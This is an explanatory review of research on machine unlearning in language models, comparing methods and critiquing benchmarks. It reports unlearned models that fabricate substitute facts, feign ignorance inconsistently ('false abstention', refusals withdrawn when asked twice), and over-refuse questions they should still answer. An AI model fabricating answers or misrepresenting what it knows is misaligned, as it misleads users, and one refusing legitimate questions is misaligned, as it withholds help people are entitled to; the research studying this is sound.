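To see how contradictions affect training, the researchers computed a gradient for each passage, the direction in which training on that passage would move the model's parameters. They took the cosine similarity of every pair of gradients. A value near 1 means two passages push the parameters the same way, a value near 0 means the directions are unrelated, and a negative value means they partly cancel out. Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages had negative similarity, compared with nearly half of the pairs of invented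 passages.

Ye and colleagues then built a set of invented passages that did not contradict one another. They listed a person's attributes, such as birthplace, education and family, and had a language model replace the true values with false but mutually consistent ones. If the birthplace became Beijing, for example, the country had to become China. The language model wrote 500 passages from this false profile, and an automatic text search rejected any that departed from it. Average similarity rose to 0.694, and almost no pairs had negative similarity. Some of that increase may reflect the passages repeating the same short list of facts.

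Finally, they trained Llama on mixtures of the two kinds of passages. The last column here applies their retain cost formula, using the model's pre-unlearning accuracies from the main comparison.

| Share of conflict-free passages | Accuracy on the forget set | Accuracy on the retain set | Retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.82 |
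| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.65 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that even a few conflicting passages undermine forgetting, because it improved only once all of them were removed. The damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep fell more gradually, and most of that improvement had already appeared with 90% of the passages removed.

Contradictions probably explain only a modest part of the damage. Without any contradictions, the retain cost was still more than twice that of gradient ascent. When all the passages conflicted, it was 0.80 in this experiment and 1.30 in the main comparison, although the model and the type of method were the same. That gap presumably comes from different training settings, and it is larger than the reduction from removing all the conflicts. AltPO's result also fits this explanation poorly, because AltPO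 has the lowest retain cost of the three counterfactual methods even though it deliberately trains toward several different answers to make the model less certain.

### Hallucination spillover

According to Ye and colleagues, a model that has learned to give false answers about one person starts to make things up about other subjects. They compare this hallucination spillover to the way refusals spread beyond the forget set.

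The Llama results fit this well. The HaluEval rate fell from 0.708 to between 0.38 and 0.45 after the three counterfactual methods, but only to about 0.66 after gradient ascent or NPO. On Mistral, two of the counterfactual methods again caused much larger drops than any other method. Plain counterfactual tuning lowered the rate only to 0.706, barely below the 0.715 after DPO toward refusals. Its hallucination cost is higher mostly because the model forgot less.

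The two refusal methods seemed to make Llama more truthful, with rates of 0.851 and 0.918. Ye and colleagues warn that this may be an artefact of HaluEval's criteria, which may favour a model that refuses too often. Both methods lowered the rate on Mistral, so refusal training doesn't raise it for every model.

The meaning of the rate depends on how the researchers used HaluEval. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can recognise a hallucination in someone else's text by showing it a question and an answer and asking whether the answer contained made-up information. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests for language models, also scores HaluEval as the percentage of texts that a model classifies correctly.

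Ye and colleagues describe the part of HaluEval in which people labelled ChatGPT's replies to general questions. Li and colleagues' labellers found hallucinations in 977 of those 5,000 replies. A model that always answered "no hallucination" would score about 80%, and one that always answered "hallucination" about 20%. If Ye and colleagues scored how well the model recognises hallucinations, the fall from 0.708 to 0.382 wouldn't show that the model invents more, and may only mean that it became more likely to call texts hallucinated.

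They don't explain their scoring, but the refusal results suggest a different procedure. A rate of 0.918 is well above what a model could get by always answering "no", and it's hard to see why frequent refusals would help a model recognise hallucinations. The rate makes more sense if the models wrote their own answers and a refusal counted as free of hallucination. That would measure fabrication more directly, but a model could then get a perfect score by refusing everything.

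### Fabrication or ordinary forgetting

Even with the right scoring, a model may give more false answers because it has lost knowledge, without having become more willing to make things up. Ye and colleagues say that spillover is distinct from ordinary forgetting, but they formally define it as a rise in the probability of any answer other than the correct one on unrelated questions, which also covers forgotten facts, noise and refusals. The counterfactual methods also usually damaged performance on the retain set most, so lost knowledge could account for some of the extra errors.

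The Mistral results allow a rough check, because three methods from different families damaged the retain set about equally:

| Method (Mistral) | Drop in retain-set accuracy | Drop in HaluEval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.241 | 0.047 |
| Refusal training | 0.250 | 0.055 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.235 | 0.113 |

Counterfactual tuning lowered the HaluEval rate about twice as much for the same loss of neighbouring knowledge. This suggests that training on falsehoods itself contributes to the reduction, although the comparison used only one model and one random seed.

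Jin and colleagues had seen signs of the same problem in 2024. DPO toward invented descriptions cut Llama 3's score on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, from 53.5 to 25.8, while gradient ascent left it at 52.5. In Phi-3, a smaller model, the score didn't change. TriviaQA scores don't distinguish invention from forgetting either. Sorting the wrong answers into fabrications, refusals and noise, as Maccoby and Wang did for TOFU, would give a clearer result. Ye and colleagues also don't report HaluEval results for the conflict-free passages, so we don't know whether consistent falsehoods affect other answers less.

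### Knowledge holes

Standard benchmarks use the same questions for every model, so they can miss damage that depends on what a particular model has unlearned. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for such damage in models with about 7 billion parameters. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set doesn't contain the answer. Their two forget sets consist of harmful text, not facts about people. One has 50 examples on subjects such as weapons and drug abuse, and the other comes from biology papers.

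They looked for holes in two ways. First, a language model wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. For a forgotten text on how to mix chemicals for a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Second, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions on any subject, rewarding it when the unlearned model answered badly. GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 1 usually meant an incomplete or garbled answer. The original models scored 1 on at most 1% of the same questions. MMLU, in the last column, is a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

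| Method | Keyword questions scoring 1 | Searched questions scoring 1 | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a Kullback–Leibler retain loss | 75.2% | 89.4% | 0.535, 0.516 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss and random answers | 38.5% | 89.4% | 0.535, 0.512 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 31.7% | 82.3% | 0.535, 0.536 |
| RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activations | 45.7% | 98.7% | 0.585, 0.574 |

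The 98.7% represents 74 of 75 questions, and Ko and colleagues had kept only questions that made the model produce gibberish during the search. It shows that such questions exist, but not that users would often ask them. The keyword questions are a better guide to the extent of the damage because nobody selected them for failure. When the researchers repeated one method with full fine-tuning and three random seeds, about 24% of the keyword questions scored 1, though the results varied greatly between runs.

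Most of these failures are meaningless text. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, one model repeated the word "here". This is a serious loss of utility, but it isn't hallucination spillover, and a test of truthfulness could miss it. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, improved after all three methods that unlearned the 50 harmful examples, probably because its questions were in their retain set.

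Ko and colleagues tracked the effects of gradient ascent with random answers during training. After 600 steps, the model still gave harmful answers to 4% of the forget-set questions, and only 0.6% of the keyword questions scored 1. After 740 steps, the harmful answers were gone, but 38.5% of the keyword questions scored 1. Nearly all the damage came while the model was unlearning its harmful answers to the last 4% of forget-set questions, so a ratio such as retain cost can depend heavily on when training stops.

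Attempts to repair the holes mostly replaced one problem with another. Further training on the failed questions restored the keyword answers but brought back harmful answers in 10% or 90% of cases, depending on the loss function. Adding failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again kept harmful answers at zero, but over three rounds the share of keyword questions scoring 1 went from 8% to 65% and then to 28%. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that also take images, based on prompts the researchers wrote by hand.

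### What fills the gap

All of these measurements concern harm outside the target, so they don't show how often a falsehood replaces the removed answer. RWKU+ records only that accuracy on the forget set fell, and a refusal, an invented birthplace and a string of noise all lower accuracy in the same way. Jin and colleagues' examples show that fabrications about real people occur, but there are too few examples to estimate how often.

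Liu and colleagues tested unlearning on 100 lesser-known people. Their method replaces the target's name with another person's, records what the model predicts next, and puts the original name back. It repeats this with 20 different names, averages the predictions, and trains the model to match the average. To measure the results, they had GPT-4 count how often a model responded that the requested information was unavailable. The model trained with their method declined more than 90% of questions about the forgotten people, although nobody had trained it on refusals.

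The averaging seems to make the model decline to answer. Twenty other people were born in many different places, so no single city stands out in the average, and "I don't know" can become the most likely reply. With only one substitute name, the model fabricated more often. This fits the runner-up account, since a model with no strong second choice is less likely to name another city. It also suggests that contradictory substitutes are harmful mainly when each one trains the model toward a different answer, whereas Liu and colleagues first combine them into one target.

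Their score, the refusal rate, doesn't distinguish fabrications from leaks, because it counts both as non-refusals.

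## Tests of whether an unlearned model admits the gap

A refusal rate has another weakness: it can't show whether a model that says "I don't know" has really lost the answer, or whether it will say the same when the user asks again. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues test for both. They call an unlearned model dishonest if it does any of the following with a forget-set question:

- confidently reproduces the removed knowledge
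- makes up an explanation or a substitute
- claims ignorance once, then drops the claim when someone rewords the question or mildly presses it

An honest unlearned model, by their definition, has lost the target knowledge, says so consistently, and remains as useful and truthful as before on everything else. Counterfactual tuning fails this standard because it trains the model to fabricate.

The forget set comes from WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that has forgotten everything should get about 25% right. Most of the experiments use Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters.

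### Asking twice

The first measure is the rejection rate, the share of open forget-set questions that the model refuses to answer. If it refuses 600 out of 1,000, the rate is 60%. The researchers then follow up each of the 600 refusals with "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" If the model refuses again in 240 cases, it has maintained 40% of its refusals. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all questions that the model refuses twice, here 24%.

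A program detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I don't know". In a sample of 4,000 answers, GPT-4.1-mini also labelled 88% of the answers the program flagged as refusals, and the program flagged 91% of the refusals GPT-4.1-mini identified.

The follow-up is a weaker test than it sounds because it asks only for a yes or no. A model that agrees with everything would score 100%, since "yes" counts as standing firm, while a model that answers "no" is marked as giving in even if it reveals nothing. The test therefore measures whether a model repeats its claim of ignorance, but not whether a user can get the answer out of it. Gu and colleagues themselves call a stable refusal necessary but not sufficient for honesty.

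They tested nine methods from three families. The table covers the feature-randomization methods on Zephyr and two methods applied on top of them. The survival rates are ratios of the published shares. The last column counts correct answers to a fixed set of general-knowledge questions, so it would fall if the model refused too often.

| Method | Refused once | Refusals that survive | Refused twice | General questions answered correctly |
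|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 83% | 1.5% | 1,591 |
| RMU | 1.4% | 14% | 0.2% | 1,597 |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 76% | 6.6% | 1,560 |
| ME+GD | 3.6% | 87% | 3.1% | 1,496 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 41% | 26.2% | 1,512 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 75% | 45.4% | 1,592 |

(The first four survival rates depend on few refusals. RMU's 1.4% is about 16 of 1,200 questions.)

### Fabrication, broken text and masked knowledge

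Feature randomization disturbs the model's internal state on forget-set text. RMU trains that state toward a fixed random vector, and BLUR refines RMU. These methods remove the target knowledge with little other damage, but the resulting models almost never admit the gap. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, the RMU model made up a description. Gu and colleagues don't count such fabrications. Still, a model that follows instructions, has lost the answers and declines only 1.4% of the questions must be responding to the rest with something other than the lost answers or a refusal.

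ME+GD fits the family less well. It trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, and its inventors report that the model then answers forget-set questions with strings of characters from several alphabets.

Gradient ascent produced broken text, as expected from its formula. On the Vioxx question, the NPO model repeated abnormal tokens. Four of the five methods in this family, including NPO, cut correct general answers from 1,591 to 53 and left the model unable to follow the instructions in another test. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, did less damage, leaving 1,332 correct answers.

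Refusal training left the knowledge in place. In a second model, with 8 billion parameters, it raised the rejection rate from 6% to only 15%, and the model maintained just 35% of those refusals after the follow-up. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell only slightly, from 71.1% to 70.7%.

Running RMU before refusal training deals with the retained knowledge, yet 59% of the refusals still disappeared when the model was asked a second time. Gu and colleagues conclude that refusal training creates a brittle façade. But the refusals they quote from the training data express unwillingness to discuss the topic and don't mention ignorance. A model trained on such replies could answer "no" without contradicting itself when asked whether it is sure it doesn't know. Some of the apparent instability may come from this mismatch between the refusals and the follow-up question.

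### False abstention

The multiple-choice test checks more directly whether a model responds to the meaning of "I don't know". Gu and colleagues add this answer as a fifth option, E, then replace its text with "I like the weather in California" and ask again. A model that picks E 70% of the time in the first version and 2% in the second is responding to the option's meaning, while one that picks E 70% of the time in both is only avoiding the other four options.

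After NPO, the 8-billion-parameter model chose "I don't know" 71.0% of the time in one version of the test and the sentence about the weather 71.1% of the time in the other. After SimNPO, it chose each 57.2% of the time. Before unlearning, the rates were 12.1% and 2.4%, so the model had at least distinguished between the two. A test with only the "I don't know" version would have ranked NPO as the most honest method.

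The option's position explains much of this. In a separate test on Zephyr, the researchers placed the extra option in a random one of the five positions. The NPO model then chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

To find out why the models favour one position, Gu and colleagues measured the entropy of the first token, which determines the chosen letter. Entropy is a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability:

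entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Five equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2.32 bits. If one token has a probability of 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.32 bits. After gradient ascent and NPO, the entropy over the full vocabulary was extremely low. The models gave very high scores to a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones, and pushed the correct answer far down, as the squeezing effect predicts. A model can therefore give "I don't know" a very high probability for reasons unrelated to ignorance.

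The swapped option reveals the false abstention. Low entropy doesn't by itself show dishonesty, because a model that reliably began its replies with "I don't know" would also have low entropy.

The paper's theoretical explanation is less convincing. It claims that NPO's loss, like gradient ascent's, can grow without limit as the target becomes unlikely, but according to the formula it levels off at zero. The researchers downloaded their NPO model instead of training it, so the severe damage may come from the settings somebody else chose.

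### ReVa, step by step

Gu and colleagues propose ReVa (refusal-vector alignment), which trains the model's internal state instead of its words.

1. **Remove the knowledge.** The starting point is a model that has already gone through RMU.
2. **Record a state of ignorance.** The model gets 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith, with instructions to admit uncertainty. The researchers record the internal state at every layer just before the reply begins and average it over the 20 questions. The result at each layer is a refusal vector, r.
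3. **Move the forget set toward that state.** On forget-set text, training reduces ‖h − c × r‖², where h is the state at one layer and c sets the strength. A heavily weighted retain loss on Wikipedia text holds other behaviour steady. Layer 18 of Zephyr's 32 worked best.

RMU uses the same loss with a random vector in place of r. ReVa therefore changes what the model does once the knowledge is gone. It takes at most 150 training steps and doesn't require a written refusal for each question.

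With ReVa, the model refused 45.4% of the questions in both rounds, compared with 26.2% for the second-best method. The abstract calls this nearly double, but it is 1.7 times as high. For more than half of the questions, the model still either didn't refuse or refused at first and then withdrew the refusal. Applying ReVa after BLUR instead of RMU raised the share refused twice to 63%, the best result in the study. ReVa didn't seem to cause over-refusal, since the model gave almost exactly as many correct general answers as before unlearning.

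Refusals after RMU and ReVa also became less common when questions were repeated. In a test with reworded follow-up questions, the refusal rate fell by about a fifth each round, from 64% in the first to 52%, 41%, 32% and finally 25% in the fifth. Asking five times isn't unusual for someone who wants an answer, and Gu and colleagues say they are measuring what ordinary users would meet under mild repetition, not resistance to a determined attacker.

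### Why refusals spread

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, prefer trained refusals partly because of how TOFU's retain-only model behaves. GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers about the forgotten authors to be hallucinations. In TOFU, Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed, but the model described her parents as a makeup artist and a research scientist. Cai and colleagues give no such count in their defence of fabrication, though this one supports their claim that models fabricate even without unlearning. Yuan and colleagues still favour refusals. If a model invents details about a real person who asked to be forgotten, others may spread them, and the person may have to disclose the true facts to correct them.

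The usual side effect of refusal training is over-refusal, where the model also refuses questions it should still answer. An ordinary retain loss does little to stop this. It keeps the probability of the correct answer from falling, but that probability hardly falls in this kind of training, and the loss does not lower the probability of a refusal.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, answer preservation, compares the two replies on each retain-set question:

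answer preservation loss = (1/β) × log(1 + (p(refusal) / p(answer))^β)

Minimising it lowers the probability of the refusal and raises that of the answer, with a weight of

W = p(refusal)^β / (p(refusal)^β + p(answer)^β)

With β at 1, a retained question whose answer has a probability of 0.70 and whose refusal has 0.02 gets a weight of 0.03. If training spills over and the probabilities become 0.10 and 0.60, the weight rises to 0.86. The correction is strongest where over-refusal has set in. (Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the change much gentler, from 0.41 to 0.54 in this example.)

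The test used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The table compares refusal training with an ordinary retain loss to refusal training with answer preservation. It shows how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduced on questions it should still answer.

| Authors to forget | Retained authors, ordinary | Retained authors, answer preservation | World facts, ordinary | World facts, answer preservation |
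|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

When the forget set contained 5% of the authors, ordinary refusal training produced a model that refused to answer almost every question. Yet the model still assigned an average token probability of 0.74 to the correct answers about retained authors. The zero utility that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues list for refusal training on this forget set therefore probably reflects over-refusal more than lost knowledge.

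Answer preservation largely solves the problem in TOFU but works less well for real people. After a Llama 3 model unlearned 20 individuals, overlap on questions about other people fell from 0.78 to 0.71 with answer preservation, and to almost zero with the ordinary retain loss. Even with answer preservation, the model's TriviaQA score fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because short trivia questions resemble the forget set too closely. When they trained only small adapters, the score fell only to 0.47.

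Answer preservation does not remove the target knowledge. When asked about the forgotten authors, the model reproduced 1% to 4% of the original answers' wording, but the average token probability of those answers stayed high, at around 0.7 for all three forget sets, as the training formula suggested. NPO lowered it to between 0.09 and 0.13. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025), an audit of unlearning methods, also found that refusal-based methods were less resistant than preference-based ones to attempts to extract the knowledge.

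### Training a boundary

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, train the model to distinguish questions it should refuse from questions it should answer. They first fine-tune it to refuse a small number of forget-set questions, because otherwise it would almost never refuse and there would be no refusals to reward in the next stage. They then use GPT-4o mini to rewrite each question so that it is about another person, for instance by replacing Stephen King with J.K. Rowling. These boundary questions look almost the same as the originals, but the model should answer them.

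The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A reply to a forget-set question gets half a point for containing a refusal phrase and half a point for naming the person. A reply to a boundary question gets half a point for not refusing and half a point for resembling the original model's answer.

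This score doesn't depend on whether the reply is true. "I can't share information about Stephen King" earns a full point, so training should favour that refusal. But a bare "I don't know" earns half a point, the same as an invented birthplace in a reply that mentions King.

On RWKU, with a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters, the results were as follows.

| Version | Score on forgotten people | Score on neighbouring facts |
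|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| First-stage refusal training only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| RULE | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| RULE without the first stage | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| RULE without proper boundary questions | 19.9 | 23.6 |

Without the boundary questions, the model refused almost everything, and even with them it lost 14 points on neighbouring facts. Zhang, Jin and colleagues plausibly claim that RULE has the best trade-off among the methods they compared, though gradient ascent with a retain loss scored higher on neighbouring facts (81.4) because it unlearned far less. They don't say how much of RULE's 14-point drop comes from refusals and how much from wrong answers.

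RULE also raised a truthfulness score from 36.4 to 50.5, and the researchers say it improved the model's "epistemic humility". As with the HaluEval gains after refusal training, the benchmark may simply give higher scores to models that decline to answer more often.

The problem recurs in models that process images. *ASRU* (2026) steers such a model's internal state toward refusal and reports that the model then declines questions it should answer. To correct this, the paper uses a second stage much like RULE's, with retained examples that closely resemble the forgotten ones.

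Like ReVa, *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) works on the model's internal state. It uses questions that the model already declines, either harmful ones or 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws. It subtracts the model's average state on the forget set from its average state on these questions. Training then shifts the state on forget-set questions by this difference and keeps the state on retain-set questions unchanged. In the version that *TULIP* (2026) describes, the shift is a multiple of the difference.

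A model that reuses its refusals to harmful questions could give the wrong reason for not answering, such as that an ordinary question is dangerous. Shen and colleagues therefore choose the layer at which the replies are most like "I don't have access to this information" and least like a warning about harm. In their example, the question is about the date of a contract between two invented companies. A retrained model and the models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO each gave a false date, while the model unlearned with LUNAR named both companies and said it couldn't determine the date. The example also undermines their stated goal of imitating a retrained model that explains its inability to answer, since their retrained model made up a date.

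### A learned phrase or knowledge of ignorance

One can object that none of these models detects a gap in its knowledge, and that training has only attached a phrase to a topic, which the model would produce whether or not the answer was still there. The evidence above leaves refusal training open to this objection, since the removed answers kept a high probability. *Replay What Matters* (2026), which builds on RULE, describes it as "learning to refuse rather than directly forgetting". Zhang, Jin and colleagues suggest that their model comes to recognise certain domains as off-limits, but a model can follow a rule about what to say and still have the answers.

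Gu and colleagues accept the objection for refusal training, but reply that ReVa gives the model the internal state it has when it really lacks an answer, so the admission should hold up better when the question changes. The higher survival rate supports this, within the limits of that measure.

A control experiment supports the reply more strongly than they claim. When they applied ReVa without RMU, the model still got 65% of the multiple-choice questions right and declined to answer only 2.4% of the open ones. They call this superficial refusal, but the model hardly refused. If ReVa had merely attached a phrase to a topic, it should have worked with or without RMU. Refusals that appear only once the knowledge is gone look more like a response to its absence. However, the experiment doesn't rule out that the settings just suit a model RMU has already altered.

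After RMU and ReVa, the model declined most open questions but almost always guessed on multiple-choice ones. It got 31% of the multiple-choice questions right, not far above chance, yet it picked "I don't know" in only 7% of cases according to one table and 3% according to another. Whether it admits ignorance seems to depend on the form of the question, which is hard to reconcile with a general awareness that the knowledge is missing.

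A better test would compare refusals with knowledge question by question, which none of these studies reports doing. Researchers could sort the forget-set questions by whether the model still picks the right answer when the options are reordered, then compare how often it declines each group. If it declines both groups equally often, it has learned to recognise the topic. If it mostly declines the questions it can no longer answer, its refusals reflect what it knows.

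A learned phrase can be good enough for a user if it consistently appears on the right questions, but it's a poor way to treat an error. If the model outputs "I don't know" while the wrong birthplace keeps most of its probability, a user who asks again may get the old mistake back.

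## Experiments that remove false statements

The experiments on TOFU and RWKU removed answers that were correct, at least in the benchmark's invented world. Removing a false answer requires a different test, in which researchers check that the falsehood is gone and then whether the model now gives the truth, a refusal, noise or another falsehood. Early work on unlearning hallucinations made only the first check.

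### Wrong answers as the forget set

In 2023, Yao and colleagues used wrong answers from HaluEval as a forget set. These answers came with the benchmark, so they weren't necessarily mistakes that the tested models would have made. They trained on 70% of the questions and held back 20% for testing. They combined gradient ascent on the wrong answers with a retain loss on TruthfulQA questions. A second version also trained the model to reply with answers to unrelated questions.

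They scored each reply by comparing it with two stored answers, one wrong and one right, using BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. A reply counted as a hallucination if it was at least 10% more similar to the wrong answer than to the right one. The table shows the results of gradient ascent on the held-back questions. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the output.

| Model | Hallucination rate before | Hallucination rate after | Diversity before | Diversity after |
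|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 60% | 9% | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| OPT-2.7B | 55% | 9% | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.5% | 8.5% | 0.47 | 0.01 |

The last column shows why the hallucination rate fell. After unlearning, only about one token in eighty was distinct, and in the published samples nearly all replies to these questions are blank. A blank reply isn't very similar to either stored answer, so it usually counts as a success. Yao and colleagues took the remaining 9% as a sign that hallucinations are harder to unlearn than harmful replies. But some of that 9% may be blank replies rather than false statements, since BERTScore gives even a blank reply some similarity to each answer.

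The rate can also leave out new falsehoods. When asked which occupations Myles Kennedy and Robert Palmer share, OPT-1.3B's answer before unlearning was that Palmer was an assistant professor at New York University. A reply like this counts as a hallucination only if it resembles the stored wrong answer more than the right one, and an invented professorship may differ about equally from both.

The improvement on held-back questions is also less impressive than it looks. Unlearning a wrong answer about one musician gives a model no information about another. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the model only has to learn which kinds of question not to answer. They describe HaluEval's questions as intentionally misleading and TruthfulQA's as straightforward, so the model can tell the two sets apart by style. It can then stop answering any question phrased like one from HaluEval,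 including questions it would have answered correctly.

Gradient ascent also damaged answers it was meant to preserve. The samples from OPT-1.3B include eight TruthfulQA questions, one of them about who is president of the United States, and after gradient ascent all eight answers are jumbled words or blank space. Yet the average usefulness score from the reward model fell only from −3.60 to −3.92 (higher is better), and Llama 2 scored higher after unlearning than before.

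The version trained on unrelated answers stayed mostly fluent on the same eight questions. When asked what happens if you tie balloons to your house, it answered, "You'll be dead before night falls!" The original model's answers were often absurd too, so these samples don't show that unlearning made the model less truthful. But they include both outcomes of the dilemma, since the other version produced noise and this one produced fluent falsehoods.

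In 2024, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained models to give neutral replies such as "I don't know" instead of blank ones. They also took their hallucinations from HaluEval, and they tested ChatGLM2 and OPT-1.3B. Diversity stayed at 0.96 and 0.89, which rules out blank output. They say they assessed accuracy in this experiment, but they report only diversity, fluency and an automatic quality score, which they label "harmful score" although higher is better. Averaged over 50 samples, this score rose from −1.70 to −0.13 for ChatGLM2 and from −2.88 to −0.12 for OPT-1.3B.

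That score doesn't show how many replies were neutral, correct or newly false. Neither study counted new falsehoods, so their results can't show whether unlearning an error makes a model's output more truthful or only makes it contain fewer claims.

### Planting an error and removing it

In *RESTOR* (2024), researchers train a model on data that corrupts what it knows, apply an unlearning method to the same data, and then test whether the model recovers the original facts. The model from before the corruption serves as a reference, which is usually missing when the goal is to unlearn errors.

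In theory, gradient ascent should do well on this test. A small gradient ascent step on a false answer changes the logits by the same amounts as a small training step toward it, but with the signs reversed. In the simple setting of the earlier derivation, where training adjusts logits directly, gradient ascent on the planted answer therefore reverses the training that planted it and brings the model back to its original probabilities, where the true answer is the most likely. If training continues past that point, the true answer gains more probability because it is the most likely alternative to the planted one.

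*RESTOR* found that gradient ascent and a method based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence failed to undo the corruption. The logit calculation can't explain this, so the cause is probably something the calculation leaves out, such as shared weights or the length of real documents. Consistent with this, recovery got worse when the documents used for unlearning were longer and contained unrelated material. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every token in a document, so a passage with one false birthplace and ten irrelevant sentences mostly trains the model against the irrelevant sentences.

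Preference-based methods, the family to which NPO belongs, did better. NPO's fading push offers a likely reason. Suppose the planting has raised a false answer to a probability of 0.95. By the time unlearning has lowered it to 0.01, NPO with β at 1 pushes at about 2% of the strength of gradient ascent:

W = (2 × 0.01) / (0.01 + 0.95) ≈ 0.02

NPO nearly stops changing the model once the planted answer has become unlikely again, whereas gradient ascent continues at full strength and disturbs other answers. With a smaller β, NPO's updates weaken more slowly, so its advantage over gradient ascent should shrink.

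Facts the model had been more confident about before the corruption were also more likely to return. This fits the runner-up account, in which removing an error helps only if the next most likely answer is true. Suppose a model originally gave the true birthplace a probability of 0.90 and the next city 0.03, a ratio of 30 to 1. If unlearning disturbs the network enough to raise the second city's logit by 1 relative to the true city's, the ratio falls to 11 to 1, and the true answer is still more likely. If the probabilities were originally 0.30 and 0.25, the same disturbance makes the wrong city more than twice as likely as the right one.

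Planted errors are a favourable case for unlearning, because the model had already learned the truth before they were introduced. Many ordinary hallucinations occur because the model never learned the fact or learned it poorly. In those cases the model's second most likely answer may also be false, and the finding about confidence suggests that unlearning is least likely to correct these errors. Gradient ascent fell short even with planted errors, which is strong evidence against relying on it to restore the truth.

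### Why a different answer can pass as forgetting

Most tests of unlearning measure only how much the new reply differs from the old one, so they can't distinguish a correction from a new error. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), in *CURaTE*, point out that a model can score well on such a test by giving a different incorrect answer.

The Desmet example shows how badly a word-overlap score can rank the outcomes. Suppose the error to remove is "Evelyn Desmet was born in London, England". The correct sentence, which ends in "Brussels, Belgium", shares five of its seven words with the error, in the same order, so its ROUGE-L overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. A new fabrication ending in "Paris, France" also scores 0.71. Lower overlap counts as better, so a string of noise, which scores zero, ranks above both.

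Bae and colleagues therefore measure how similar a reply is to each of a set of refusals, such as "I don't know", and take the highest score. A new wrong city or a string of noise should score poorly. They applied the test to TruthfulQA, using all 817 questions as the forget set and adding them in three stages. The change excludes gradient ascent, the aggressive option in the dilemma, because that method only trains the model away from an answer and has no target reply.

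The CURaTE method never changes the language model. A separate, much smaller model turns each question into a vector and compares it with the stored vectors of questions that somebody has asked to block. If the similarity to the closest match reaches a threshold, the system returns one of 229 prepared refusals. Otherwise the language model answers the question.

The small model has to match rewordings without blocking questions that merely look alike. Bae and colleagues trained it on 6,000 ordinary questions, which they had another language model paraphrase and also alter so that the wording stayed similar but the answer changed. With d as the distance between two questions (one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors), the loss on each pair is

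- ½ × d² for questions with the same meaning
- ½ × max(0, 0.5 − d)² for questions with different meanings

The first term pulls paraphrases together, and the second pushes lookalikes at least 0.5 apart. When Bae and colleagues replaced the lookalikes with random questions, the filter still blocked nearly every question it should have, but only 58% of the questions it blocked should have been blocked, compared with 90% when the lookalikes were used.

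The table shows TruthfulQA results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model after the first and last stages. PO is refusal training with a retain loss, and O3 trains an add-on module for the forget set. The neighbouring questions resemble those in the forget set but have different answers. For example, a question about EU countries with large oil reserves has a neighbour about EU countries that produce a lot of wine.

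| Method | Similarity to a refusal | Score on neighbouring questions | Accuracy on common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| PO | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.38 / 0.32 |
| O3 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.27 / 0.26 |
| CURaTE | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.82 / 0.81 |

O3 had the best refusal score after the last stage, but it also cut accuracy on common-sense questions to about 25%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. After PO, the model answered almost no neighbouring questions correctly. CURaTE did far less damage, although its score on neighbouring questions still fell by 12% to 15%, presumably because the filter blocked some of them.

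The refusal scores are also less precise than they look. The original model scores 0.54 while answering normally, so the useful range is only 0.54 to 1. CURaTE's refusals come from a fixed list, so the test mostly measures how often the filter recognised a question. If the scoring set contains the same phrases, each refusal scores exactly 1, and CURaTE's scores would mean that it refused about 99% of the questions in the first stage and 97% in the last.

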